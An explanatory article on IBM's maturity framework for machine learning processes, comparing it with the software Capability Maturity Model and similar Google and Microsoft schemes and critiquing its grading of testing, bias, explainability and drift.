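# The IBM maturity framework for machine learning processes (Akkiraju et al., 2018 and 2020)

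## What is the framework, and what did it take from software engineering?

A maturity model is a scale of stages that an organisation uses to grade how disciplined its way of working is. The IBM maturity framework applies such a scale to companies' work on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Akkiraju, Sinha and colleagues set it out in a November 2018 preprint, *Characterizing machine learning process*. All eight authors worked for IBM, at its Watson division or at the Almaden Research Center in San Jose, California. The same eight people published a shorter version, *Characterizing Machine Learning Processes*, in the proceedings of the 2020 Business Process Management conference.

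Rama Akkiraju, the first author, worked at IBM Watson, which sold AI services to other companies. The paper's examples mostly come from such services, including speech-to-text and sentiment detection. She and her co-authors base their advice on "personal experience" of building large models for commercial use. They ran no survey or experiment and did not compare companies that follow the advice with companies that don't.

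The paper has several sections of advice and a sample table that grades nine areas of work ("capabilities") on five levels. Akkiraju et al. left the full framework out of both versions for lack of space and promised to put it on IBM's website.

### Humphrey's five levels

The five levels and the title come from the software engineer Watts Humphrey. He wrote *Characterizing the Software Process: A Maturity Framework* (1987) for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a way to judge the companies that supplied its software. IBM kept his subtitle. The IBM authors cite the 1988 version, an article with the same title in the magazine *IEEE Software*.

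The idea had started at IBM, where Ron Radice and his colleagues, working under Humphrey, adapted Philip Crosby's five-stage quality management grid to software. Humphrey took the adapted version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) tell this history in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, which developed Humphrey's levels into a detailed Capability Maturity Model (CMM).

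At the *initial* level, people improvise. A company may have written procedures, but nobody makes sure people follow them. By Humphrey's test, an organisation is probably at this level if its staff drop the procedures in a crisis and go back to merely coding and testing.

At the *repeatable* level, managers control commitments, costs, schedules and changes, so a team can repeat what it has done before but may struggle with new kinds of work. Humphrey's example is a group that has always written compilers and cannot rely on that experience when it has to write a control program.

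An organisation reaches the *defined* level when it writes down a standard process, trains people in it and lets each project adapt it. Humphrey called this level only qualitative, because the organisation has little data on how well the process works. At the *managed* level, it collects that data by measuring the quality and cost of each step.

At the *optimizing* level, a company uses its measurements to change the process. Humphrey's rule of thumb is that finding and fixing a bug takes one to four hours by inspecting code and 15 to 20 hours by testing. A company that knows its own figures can move effort from one method to the other.

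The software maturity levels are based on statistical control, an idea from manufacturing. A process is under statistical control if people who repeat the work in roughly the same way get approximately the same result. Humphrey argued that once a process is under control, only a better process can produce consistently better results. He reported preliminary tests on some 35 projects in ten organisations and judged that the levels described them reasonably well. The top levels had less evidence behind them. As late as 1993, Paulk and colleagues called levels 4 and 5 "relatively unknown territory" for software and said that they had defined them largely by analogy with other industries.

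### The case for a new framework

Akkiraju and colleagues give two reasons for reinterpreting the software scale. One is that a trained model is fundamentally different from a programmed application. It learns from data, needs several rounds of improvement before its accuracy is acceptable, and may never reach 100%. The data need their own process of acquisition, annotation (attaching the right answer to each example), preparation, quality checks, sampling and augmentation (making extra examples by altering real ones). There are new jobs, such as data annotator and fairness tester, and engineers must compare versions of training data and models as well as code. Fairness and explanation also become concerns, which Akkiraju and colleagues think traditional software "doesn't have to deal with". That last point is too strong, since a hand-written lending rule can be unfair too.

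*Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, a 2019 study of Microsoft by Amershi, Begel and colleagues, independently supports the point about data. They interviewed 14 software engineers and collected 551 survey replies. Getting, cleaning and managing data ranked as the top challenge among respondents with little, medium and long experience of AI alike. They concluded that discovering, managing and versioning data is much harder than doing the same with code.

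Akkiraju et al. contrast machine learning with traditional software, which they claim is "always accurate barring defects". This claim does not hold up well under either of two definitions of a defect. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) counts flaws in the specification and design, as well as in the code, if they stop a system from doing its job. On that definition the claim is close to a tautology, because nearly anything that makes a program wrong is a defect. If a defect means only that the code departs from its specification, the claim is false. For example, a payroll program can follow its specification exactly and still pay people the wrong amount because whoever wrote the specification misread the tax rules.

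Breck, Cai and colleagues had already drawn the contrast better in *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper from Google. They observe that engineers can hardly specify a model's behaviour in advance, because it depends on the data. Someone can in principle state the right output of a payroll program for every input, but nobody can do this for a sentiment classifier, so its developers settle for a target error rate on a test set.

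The stronger part of the argument against using the CMM for machine learning concerns data, for which the CMM has no process area. "Probabilistic" behaviour does not by itself make the CMM unsuitable, because Humphrey took his theory from factories, where some variation between items is normal and the task is to keep it within limits.

The other reason is that academic researchers leave out work that companies must do. In a company, somebody has to decide what business goal a model serves, describe the data it needs, and find the money. Akkiraju and colleagues give this job to the offering manager, IBM's name for the person who sets a model's goals and answers for it to clients. The offering manager estimates a data budget and argues for it before the finance department. Akkiraju and colleagues warn that companies often underestimate how long approval takes, which leaves the data scientists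 waiting.

Customisation is another gap. A general-purpose model is not trained on a particular client's products, policies or vocabulary, and Akkiraju et al. give this as one reason companies' first AI models disappointed them.

This is a fair complaint about academic papers but a weaker argument for replacing the CMM, because software engineering may already cover what the machine learning literature leaves out. Requirements management and project planning are among the first practices an organization needs to leave level 1 of the CMM, although the CMM lacks a way to turn requirements into data.

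### One grade or nine

The IBM framework's largest departure from the CMM is in how it structures the maturity scale, a change the IBM authors never discuss. In the CMM, Paulk and colleagues divide software work into 18 key process areas and place each at exactly one level. Project planning belongs to level 2, peer review to level 3, quantitative process management to level 4 and defect prevention to level 5. An organisation reaches the next level by meeting all the goals of the areas at that level, and it receives a single number as its overall rating.

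The levels are ordered on the theory that improvements fail when a company attempts them too early. If a company writes down an engineering process before its managers can control a schedule, it will abandon the process at the first deadline. If it starts measuring before its projects share a defined process, the numbers will be hard to compare across projects. Paulk and colleagues accept that a level 1 company can benefit from peer reviews, but they do not expect it to keep doing them under pressure.

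Akkiraju and colleagues instead define all five levels for every capability. In their sample table, both data annotation and awareness of bias have an initial stage and an optimizing stage. A company could therefore be at level 5 for data annotation and level 1 for awareness of bias, and they give no rule for combining the nine grades. Their table is closer to the big-data maturity models they review, most of which are grids that rate several parts of a business over four to six phases.

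A grid gives a finer diagnosis than Humphrey's levels, but it doesn't make an organisation's next priorities readily apparent, as he intended his levels to do. A company with nine different grades has to work out for itself whether to fix its annotation or its error analysis first, and whether weakness in one makes effort on the other pointless.

### Does a better process give better software?

The IBM framework keeps the CMM's premise that a better process yields better products. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) tested this premise for ordinary software in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, using 30 products from one large IT firm. Products made at higher CMM maturity had higher quality. Higher maturity also took extra effort, but the savings from better quality were larger, so development time and effort both fell overall.

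The same three researchers had given figures in a conference paper two years earlier, apparently on the same 30 products. Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998), in *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, followed a division that wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a planning system between 1984 and 1996. They measured quality by the defects that developers and customers found in testing, and fitted equations of this form:

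$$\ln(\text{cycle time}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(\text{quality}) + \beta_2 \ln(\text{maturity}) + \beta_3 \ln(\text{size}) + \beta_4 \ln(\text{ambiguity}) + \varepsilon$$

Ambiguity is how unclear the requirements were. Both sides of the equation are logarithms, so $\beta_1$ is the percentage change in development time for a 1% change in quality. A 1% gain in quality cut development time by 0.45% and effort by 0.61%, so a product with 10% higher quality would take about 4% less time and 6% less effort. Each round of process improvement raised quality by less than the one before.

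These numbers are respectable, but they come from one division working on one system. The division's maturity rose over the same years that its programmers gained experience and their tools presumably improved, and it is hard to separate the effects of these changes by following a single firm over time.

The 2011 study shares that weakness but has far more data. Harter and colleagues analysed 7,545 defects in a system of 7.7 million lines, written while one firm rose from level 1 to level 5. Defects were less likely to be severe at higher levels. The benefit was smaller where requirements were ambiguous or incomplete, which is worrying for machine learning because a model's behaviour is hard to specify.

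Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects in four organisations and found that most of the factors thought to drive effort, quality and development time mattered less than earlier research had suggested. However, all the projects were at level 5, so they could not measure what a company gains by reaching that level.

Critics often complain that maturity models burden small firms, and staffing figures from Humphrey, who helped develop the CMM, support this complaint. He wanted a full-time group working on the process, about 1% to 2% the size of the development staff, and doubted that a group of fewer than four could be fully effective. A group of four would be 1% to 2% of a staff of 200 to 400. He also wanted a separate assurance group of 5% to 10%. Paulk and colleagues wrote the CMM with large government contractors in mind, asked everyone else to use judgement in interpreting the practices,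 and warned that moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years.

IBM's sample table lists six roles for its nine capabilities, from offering manager to AI operations manager. In a start-up with three engineers, each would hold two of these roles. The framework does not include a lighter version for such a company.

### The claim to be first

In 2018 Akkiraju and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, their work was "the first maturity framework to characterize a machine learning process". Two competing works are relevant to that claim.

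Sculley (2016) presented Google's ML Test Score in a workshop paper, *What's your ML Test Score?*, two years before the IBM preprint, and Breck and colleagues described it in full in 2017. It consists of 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with totals of 7, 7, 7 and 1 therefore scores 1, which on Google's scale means the system may have "serious holes in reliability". A score above 5 counts as exceptional.

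Breck and colleagues also tried out the score in interviews with 36 Google teams. No single test was in use at more than 80% of them. One speech team had concluded that its system could not be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked whether the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had not considered the question.

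Google had a graded scale for machine learning practice, the ML Test Score, and had tried it on real teams before IBM published its own scale. Unlike IBM's, the ML Test Score rates one system at a time and does not cover how a company sets a model's goals or instructs its annotators.

Microsoft's maturity model came a few months after the IBM preprint. Amershi and colleagues also took the CMM as their inspiration and called their model "a first maturity model". Survey respondents rated the stages of work they spent most time on against six statements: whether the team has goals for the stage, does it consistently, documents it, automates it, measures it and keeps improving it. The maturity score is the average of the six ratings. It correlated with the respondents' own ratings of how effective their practices were, with coefficients from 0.50 to 0.76 depending on the stage. This is modest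 support for the premise in machine learning itself, because the same people supplied both numbers and someone who thinks well of their team will tend to score it high on each. Amershi and colleagues left defining maturity levels for later work.

Of the IBM, Google and Microsoft frameworks, IBM's was the first to apply the CMM's five named levels to the whole life of a model, so its claim to be first holds in that narrow sense. Akkiraju and colleagues' broader claim that their work was "the first of its kind" was doubtful in 2018. It was harder to defend in 2020, when they repeated it in the conference version without citing Google's score or Microsoft's model.

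## How does it grade the building and testing of a model?

Akkiraju and colleagues divide a model's life into eight steps, from setting its goals to running it for clients, and make particular people responsible for each. The sample table turns only a little of the paper's advice into maturity levels, so a company could score well on the table and still ignore some of the best advice.

### The eight steps

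The offering manager first decides what the model must be good at. They write test cases and set minimum thresholds for accuracy and speed, then check every later version against them. In companies new to machine learning, this job tends to fall to the data scientists. Akkiraju et al. object that choosing a model's purpose is not a data scientist's role.

A content manager finds sources of training data, checks that the company may legally use them, negotiates with vendors and manages the data budget. The content manager also maintains data lineage, the record of where data came from, how people changed it and which models trained on it. This advice comes from past failures. Most organisations the IBM authors had seen kept no disciplined record of lineage, and many ignored licence terms. Data scientists stored training data on their own laptops, and some of it was lost when a company upgraded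 the laptops or retired a server. The models were still in use, but their owners no longer had the data they needed to improve them.

Akkiraju and colleagues recommend making one data manager responsible for all the data the company acquires, and storing and versioning all of it. They also want records that let a model's owner find its datasets and a dataset's owner find every person and model that uses it. A company needs the second kind of record when a supplier withdraws a licence and it has to work out which models are affected. They discuss data governance more briefly, recommending that companies control who has access and respect the restrictions that come with each source. The 2020 version omits the passages on lineage, governance and data quality checks, but still lists lineage among the content manager's duties.

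The data lead collects and labels the data. Cleaning and selection both discard examples, so a team should plan to collect more than it will use and select examples before paying anyone to label them. Annotators need unambiguous definitions and guidelines that the team revises as questions come up. A model can save time by suggesting labels for people to check, but the framework does not address the risk that tired annotators will accept wrong suggestions. It also recommends measuring data quality before use (for speech, the signal-to-noise ratio) and running experiments with different mixtures of real and synthetic data.

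The training lead and the data lead then prepare the features, the form in which data reaches the learning algorithm. These can be raw characters or pixels, measures that an expert has designed, or "latent" features that another model has already learned. Raw features require a lot of data, expert ones transfer badly to new subjects, and latent ones are hard to explain. Even how a program splits text into words matters. For sentiment analysis, it should keep emoticons and slang intact because they carry much of the sentiment.

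The training lead chooses the algorithm and runs the experiments. The team should version its data and settings along with its code, or it will not be able to repeat an experiment. When engineers take over a data scientist's scripts, they often rewrite them to run faster, and the two versions begin to diverge. Shared packages for preparing data reduce this problem.

The training lead "does not have access to the test cases". This is among the most useful rules in the paper, since a developer who knows the test can tune a model to pass it without improving the model. But the rule has gaps, because the training lead splits the labelled data into training, development and test sets, and the test lead passes on the patterns behind failed test cases. After several rounds, the training lead will know a good deal about the test. A team could address this by keeping another set of cases whose failures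 nobody discusses, but Akkiraju and colleagues don't propose it.

The test lead compares each version of a model with its predecessors and, where possible, with competitors' services. A model that has learned from new data should be tested on new cases, but changing the test makes its score hard to compare with earlier ones. The IBM authors admit that there is no perfect solution. They keep the old cases, add new ones and run every version on all of them, which at least shows whether a new version fails cases that earlier versions got right. They also suggest testing with users where people disagree about the right answer, as when one reader sees a complaint and another sees a neutral remark.

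The description of deployment is a single short paragraph. The deployment lead chooses the memory, processors and number of running copies to suit the expected demand, and engineers package the model so that other software can call it. The last step is operations, which the operations, data and training teams share. The deployment team logs the real inputs that clients send (payload data), and the training lead uses them to retrain the model.

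### The seven engineering rows

Seven of the nine rows in the sample table concern engineering. Each row names a broad capability but grades only one practice within it. For example, the row for the training pipeline grades only whether the code is modular.

At the initial level of the goal-setting row, a team wants to "build world-class models" but has not decided for whom or for what kind of data. At the repeatable level, the team sets a goal such as 90% accuracy in sentiment analysis on any type of data, without knowing whether that is achievable. At the defined level, the whole organisation accepts that scope matters, and the team begins to consider particular industries and users. At the managed level, the team revises its goals after each iteration and tells clients what to expect. At the optimizing level, it also has tools to monitor its targets, declares its training data and known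 biases, and states clearly what the model is and is not for.

In the row on error categories, a team at the first level uses single scores such as precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). At the repeatable level, the team uses a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's answers with the right ones and shows which classes the model mixes up. At the defined level, the team works out what its test data cover and lists its own error types. At the managed level, software sorts errors by severity. At the optimizing level, the software also assigns errors to the team's own types, and the team decides what to fix first by type and severity. The team may also break errors down by features of the data, such as topic or sentence length.

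The other five rows begin and end as follows.

| Practice and role | Initial | Optimizing |
|---|---|---|
| Data annotation (data manager) | The team has initial guidelines | The team optimises cost and results, and updates its guidelines promptly when models need it |
| Feature processing (training lead) | Feature code is mixed up with data preparation, and training and testing may follow different steps | Training and testing share a separate module that adds very little delay |
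| Modular training code (training lead) | Each data scientist decides | Data scientists share reusable modules and routinely experiment with them |
| Test metrics and goals (test lead) | None | Goals and metrics suit the field in which clients will use the model |
| Quality measurement (quality assurance lead) | None | The team has tools that measure quality with a well-defined metric |

### Scoring a team

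A hypothetical team building a classifier to find complaints in a bank's incoming email would score 2 for goal setting, 3 for annotation, 1 for features, 2 for training code, 2 for test metrics, 3 for quality measurement and 2 for error categories. The team wants 90% accuracy on all email without knowing whether this is possible. It sends difficult messages to experts for labelling and easy ones to other workers. It has a confusion matrix and a well-defined set of quality metrics, but its training code removes emoticons and its test code leaves them in.

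The team's lowest score is 1 and its mean is 15/7, or about 2.1. Akkiraju and colleagues do not explain which of these, if either, is the organisation's level. Google's ML Test Score is the lowest of its four totals, and the same approach would put the team at level 1 rather than about level 2.

The choice between the mean and the minimum affects what the team does next. Raising annotation from 3 to 5 increases the mean to 2.4 but leaves the minimum at 1. Raising feature processing from 1 to 2 increases the mean to only 2.3 but brings the minimum up to 2. A manager who has to report an average will be tempted to perfect the annotation. That would be a mistake, because the team cannot fully trust any of its test results while the training and test code treat emoticons differently. The minimum is the better guide for this team, though it would be too harsh on a lone data scientist whose only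 weakness was the lack of a shared code library.

Another group at IBM did adopt a scoring rule, in *AI maturity framework for enterprise applications* (Vaish, Agrawal, Kapoor and Parkin, 2021). They rank an AI feature from 0 to 3 on each of seven dimensions, combine the ranks into one score and label the result silver, gold or platinum. Their rule grades the finished feature, including its effect on revenue, so it can't be applied unchanged to a team's working methods.

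### Weak levels and missing rows

Some of the levels are hard to tell apart. For quality measurement, a managed team has "automated means" of measuring quality with a well-defined metric, and an optimizing team has "tools" for doing so. Two assessors could easily give the same team different grades. Owning a tool is also no evidence that a team would meet Humphrey's top level, which required a company to use its measurements to change how it works.

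The lowest levels are also inconsistent between rows. A team with no quality metrics is at the initial level, but the initial level for annotation includes guidelines, so a team without guidelines has no level. Relying on summary figures such as precision and recall earns a 2 in the row on test metrics, but having only those figures earns a 1 in the row on error categories.

In the feature-processing row, a team at the managed level (level 4) understands how much a separate module slows the model down, but may have removed important features to compensate. A team could therefore move from level 3 to level 4 and end up with a less accurate model.

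More importantly, there is no row for deployment, although it is one of the eight steps, or for drift, which companies are advised to monitor. There is also no row for lineage or governance. Annotation is the only practice graded under data pipeline management, so a team could score 5 there even if its only copy of the training data was on a laptop.

Akkiraju and colleagues call the table a "snippet", and the full framework may have filled these gaps. In both the 2018 and 2020 versions of the paper, they offered the full framework on request or "shortly" on the website, but there is no sign that IBM ever posted it. In March 2021, Vaish and colleagues referred readers to the paper itself for how to assess a machine learning process. IBM's web page *The IBM Maturity Model for GenAI Adoption*, last updated in December 2023, presents the seven-dimension scheme as the forerunner of its new model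 and does not mention Akkiraju's. IBM may have given the full version to people who asked, but a company that wants to grade itself today has only the table's nine rows.

### Using a bought model

The framework assumes that a company trains its own models, but many companies now pay for access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another firm has trained, and instruct it with written prompts. In *Navigating MLOps*, Stone, Patel and colleagues (2025) recommend training a custom language model only if the business needs a specialised one and has good proprietary data, ample computing power, experts and the capacity for regular maintenance. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 teams that had AI agents in use or on trial and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models without further training.

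The row on modular training code doesn't apply to teams like these, because they have no training code. They also have less data to annotate. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026), a survey that also covers language models, says that companies adapting a foundation model need small, carefully chosen datasets instead of the large labelled ones they once needed. A team that only writes prompts still needs labelled examples for its tests, and therefore guidelines for labelling them.

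Feature processing no longer applies in its original form, because the foundation model extracts its own features from the text. The team instead writes the prompt and chooses which documents to supply with it. The principle behind the row still holds, because a test means little if the live service uses a different prompt.

If the complaint team bought a model and dropped the rows on features and training code, its remaining scores would be 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2. Its minimum would rise from 1 to 2 and its mean from 2.1 to 2.4, even though the team had not improved. Grades from before and after such a switch are therefore not comparable.

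The framework's criteria for goal setting, test metrics, quality measurement and error categories all still apply. Many teams would score poorly on the testing rows. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no curated set of tasks with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate language-model products, cites an earlier finding that 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc.

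Akkiraju has since worked on such a system. She and Anbang Xu, another 2018 author, moved to the chip company NVIDIA and helped write *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025), about an assistant that answers employees' questions. The team logged questions and answers and collected 495 "thumbs down" ratings in three months. It found that 26 came from sending a question to the wrong part of the system, and estimated that about 16 came from rewording a question badly. It classed the other 453 (91.5%) as "other errors". In the sample table, a process for defining error types is enough for level 3, even if the types the team counts cover less than a tenth of the errors.

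The rows on training can also become relevant again, as they did in the NVIDIA work. Shukla and colleagues replaced the large model that routed questions with one about a tenth of its size, further trained on their own examples. Accuracy stayed at 96% and the time per question fell from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. Payload logging was harder than the 2018 advice implies, because company privacy rules restricted storing complete questions and answers.

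Running each version on old and new cases matters more with a bought model, because the supplier decides when the model changes. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) note in *Test Before You Deploy* that suppliers sometimes update a model without announcing a new version. They propose that customers block an update until it passes tests for the specific failures that would hurt them, since overall scores can hide these failures.

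Suppliers also withdraw models altogether. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined public code on GitHub and estimated that 82% of the changes away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. One application identified every dog as a golden retriever, which hid the failure. Only 4.5% of the messages describing these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Some developers probably tested without saying so, and public code includes many abandoned hobby projects, so companies may do better.

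Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a team that follows the 2018 advice to keep its old test cases should also run each one several times on every new version. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements in which running each test case only once missed 42% of the cases where a model's behaviour had reliably changed.

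## What does it ask about bias, explanation and monitoring?

A model learns by picking up regularities in its data, so Akkiraju and colleagues object only to "undesirable biases", which they blame on vague goals.

### Vague goals and other causes of bias

Akkiraju and colleagues give the example of a face recognition service. If an offering manager asks for a "world-class" model, the data scientists have to guess which groups of people it must work for. A better goal, which they call "non-disputable", lists the genders, age groups, races and ethnicities that the service must detect, using categories from a neutral body such as the United Nations. It also requires at least 90% accuracy on test sets that the offering manager's team has balanced across all these groups.

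This is a real improvement on "world-class", because it tells the team which faces to collect before training starts. But a balanced test set doesn't guarantee balanced results. Suppose the test set has ten groups of equal size, and the service is right 94% of the time for nine of them and 54% of the time for the tenth:

$$\frac{9 \times 94\% + 54\%}{10} = 90\%$$

The service meets the goal but gets nearly half of one group wrong. The offering manager can catch this only by applying the 90% threshold to each group separately, which the goal as worded doesn't require.

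Commercial services had already shown this pattern. In February 2018, nine months before the IBM preprint, Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested three services that classify faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, roughly balanced by gender and skin type.

| Service | Accuracy, all faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
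|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 65.3% | 99.7% |

Microsoft and Face++ would both have met a 90% goal on this test set. If the two genders and two skin types had been exactly balanced, Face++ would have just missed it at 89.5%, but Microsoft would still have passed at 92.9%. Akkiraju and colleagues warn that users may complain about face recognition that fails on some races. They don't mention that researchers had just found a similar failing in IBM's own service.

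The results also show why a team should test combinations of groups. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Testing every combination requires a lot of data. Two genders, five age groups and six ethnicities make 60 combinations, and the team would need about 384 faces for each one to measure an accuracy near 90% to within three percentage points (with 95% confidence). That adds up to about 23,000 labelled faces for testing alone.

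The choice of categories is also open to dispute. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and people within one category can look very different.

A model can meet a precise goal with a threshold for every group and still be biased. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, name two sources of bias in training data: prejudice in the labels, and sampling that includes too many or too few people from some group. Suppose a bank trains a loan model on the past decisions of officers who turned down good applicants from one district. If the test set contains the same officers' decisions, the model can score 90% in every district by reproducing their prejudiced decisions.

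Akkiraju and colleagues acknowledge another cause, which is that companies rarely have the money and time to collect fully representative data. Even a company that knows exactly what it wants may be unable to pay for it.

The cause can also be hard to find. Quartz reported that IBM told the *Gender Shades* researchers it had been working on the problem for nine months. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues then tested the August 2018 version of IBM's service on a close copy of the parliamentary photographs in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). The service classified gender correctly for 82.5% of darker-skinned women and for at least 98.5% of every other group.

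The researchers first suspected skin colour, but lightening the skin in the photographs corrected the answer for only five or nine of the 212 darker-skinned women, depending on the method. They also considered hair length, because 29 of the 33 women the service misclassified as men had short hair, but the gap persisted in classifiers that were given only the face. The remaining evidence pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to makeup, which a classifier had learned to treat as strong evidence that a face was a woman's. A separate threshold for darker-skinned women would have exposed the failure but not its cause, which took a research project to find.

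### Declaring a model's biases

Since no company can remove every bias, Akkiraju and colleagues think it more practical to declare a model's biases than to pretend it has none. The offering manager should tell clients what data the model learned from. Akkiraju and colleagues compare this disclosure to the nutrition label on packaged food, which lets buyers judge whether a snack is right for them. They expect some companies to have little incentive to disclose what data they used, though regulated industries may require it.

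A list of training data is only part of such a declaration. A client who learns that a face service was trained on photographs of celebrities may suspect that it does worse on some faces, but can't tell which ones or by how much.

Three months earlier, Arnold and colleagues, another group at IBM, had proposed a fuller label called a factsheet. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. VentureBeat reported that Aleksandra Mojsilović, a member of the group, also compared factsheets to nutrition labels. The maturity paper doesn't cite the proposal.

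A factsheet would give a service's accuracy for each relevant group, such as each age group or gender. The supplier would state whether it had checked each dataset for bias, how it had corrected any bias it found, and how the correction affected other performance measures. It would also describe its checks for drift and any redress for people the service harms. It could add new test results later but never delete old ones. A client would learn much more from this than from a description of the training data.

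The main weakness is that suppliers would volunteer the information and run the tests themselves, at least at first. They could also answer any question with "Proprietary". A revised version of the proposal illustrates this with a factsheet for an invented fingerprint service. The supplier admits that the service works less well for children and for people who have done manual labour. It reports no systematic differences between groups in its own test, which it ran on its employees and other office workers in the building. A careful buyer would notice that these people are unlikely to have worn fingerprints. The supplier answers the question about how it monitors drift only with "Proprietary".

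IBM later turned the idea into software. BigDATAwire's *A Nutrition Label for AI* (2021) describes a planned addition to IBM's Watson OpenScale that would examine a model and produce a PDF with information about its bias.

In the European Union, the AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. It will also require makers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, to tell business customers about the systems' accuracy and known risks. This duty will apply only from 2 December 2027 because legislators postponed the deadline for most high-risk systems, as Mills reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026).

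The comparison with food labels fails when a model makes decisions about other people. The person who reads a nutrition label usually eats the food or feeds it to their family. With a loan model, the bank reads the label but the errors harm the applicants, so a declaration helps them only if the bank acts on it.

### How much explanation does a model need?

Akkiraju and colleagues argue that how transparent a model needs to be depends on its use. A model that approves loans has to withstand an audit, so it needs more transparency than one that gauges what people on social media think of a product. The team should decide this before training, because it affects which algorithm the data scientist can choose.

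Some people argue by analogy with medicine that full explanation may be unnecessary. Nobody fully understands how certain medicines work, yet patients take them because they trust their doctors. Akkiraju and colleagues report this analogy without endorsing it and leave open whether it suits business.

The drug analogy is a weak argument for doing without explanations, because patients have other grounds for trust. Clinical trials measure what a drug does, and regulators review the results. The analogy therefore supports replacing explanation with very thorough testing, which few models used in business receive. Even with such testing, a rejected loan applicant would still need a reason they can challenge or act on.

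It is sensible to base the need for explanations on how a model is used, but a company that sells a general-purpose service doesn't control that use. A client might buy a sentiment model to study product reviews and later use it to rate call-centre staff. An employee with a low rating would have good reason to ask for an explanation that the supplier never planned to provide.

Developers may also need explanations that no client has requested. Muthukumar and colleagues discovered the role of makeup with a method that identifies which parts of a face are enough for a classifier to answer "female". They worked at IBM Research but could see only the outputs of IBM's commercial classifier, so they couldn't apply the method to it. Instead, they trained a simpler substitute, which was right for just 70.5% of darker-skinned women. Their finding about makeup therefore comes from the substitute and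 only suggests how the product behaves.

### The bias and transparency rows

The last two rows of the sample table grade awareness of undesirable bias and of explainability. A "global" explanation describes the model as a whole, while a "local" one identifies the features that contributed to a single prediction.

| Level | Undesirable bias | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The team is unaware of any bias | The team is unaware that explanation matters |
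| Repeatable | It knows about a fixed list of explicit biases, such as gender, age and race | It knows that explanation matters |
| Defined | It knows about a broad range of explicit biases, but not implicit ones | It gives some global explanation, such as the algorithm and training information |
| Managed | It knows about both explicit and implicit biases | It gives global and local explanations and adapts them to the user's background |
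| Optimizing | It also measures the risk of bias automatically and informs stakeholders | Users can flag attributes that the model seems to have learned wrongly and appeal certain predictions, and the team can adjust the model in response |

The bias row is the weaker of the two. It doesn't define "explicit" or "implicit" bias, and a team can reach level 4 just by knowing about more kinds of bias. Only level 5 requires measuring bias, and no level requires correcting it. A team that can describe every kind of bias but has fixed none of them gets a 4, while a team that measures and fixes its model's errors by gender and age but hasn't thought about other biases gets a 2.

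Humphrey's original levels suggest a better order. A company could adopt a standard bias check for all its models at level 3, measure the gaps between groups at level 4, and use those measurements to remove their causes at level 5. The sample table puts declaring known biases at the top level of goal setting, but this could also come earlier, because a team could write a declaration as soon as it had tested its model on different groups.

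The transparency row is more useful because, from level 3 upwards, a team has to produce something that an assessor can inspect. But it conflicts with the advice that a model's use should determine how much explanation it needs. A sentiment service whose clients want only a general description can't rise above level 3, even if its team has chosen the right amount of explanation. A company would do better to set a target level for each model than to aim for level 5 everywhere.

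The framework also introduces appeals too late. A bank can have an employee review rejected loan applications long before it can generate explanations for novices and experts, and the review may matter more to the applicants. Adjusting the model in response to user feedback is risky, because an applicant with large debts has an incentive to flag debt as irrelevant. Akkiraju and colleagues don't explain how a team should check such feedback.

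Both rows list the AI operations manager as responsible, but the text of the 2018 paper makes the offering manager responsible for ensuring that a model is fair, transparent and free of undesirable biases. The text is more consistent with the rest of the argument, because if bias comes from vague goals, the person who sets the goals should answer for it.

### Drift and misalignment

Drift is an unforeseen change over time in the statistical properties of the variable a model predicts. If shoppers' tastes change, for example, a recommendation model trained on their old preferences becomes less useful. Akkiraju and colleagues advise companies to keep collecting test data from various sources and to watch for significant changes in accuracy. When companies find one, they should gather new labelled examples, check whether the old labels still hold, and retrain the model.

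Measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which may take years to arrive, for example when a bank is waiting to find out whether a borrower repays. Arnold and colleagues also want suppliers to state whether their service can compare the data it receives in use with its training data, a comparison that doesn't require those answers.

Comparing inputs can reveal a change in $P(x)$, the mix of inputs $x$ that the model receives, but only labelled examples can reveal a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between an input and its right answer $y$. For example, customers might start emailing a bank about a new app, which changes the mix of emails but not what counts as a complaint. The bank could also change its definition of a complaint while the emails stayed the same.

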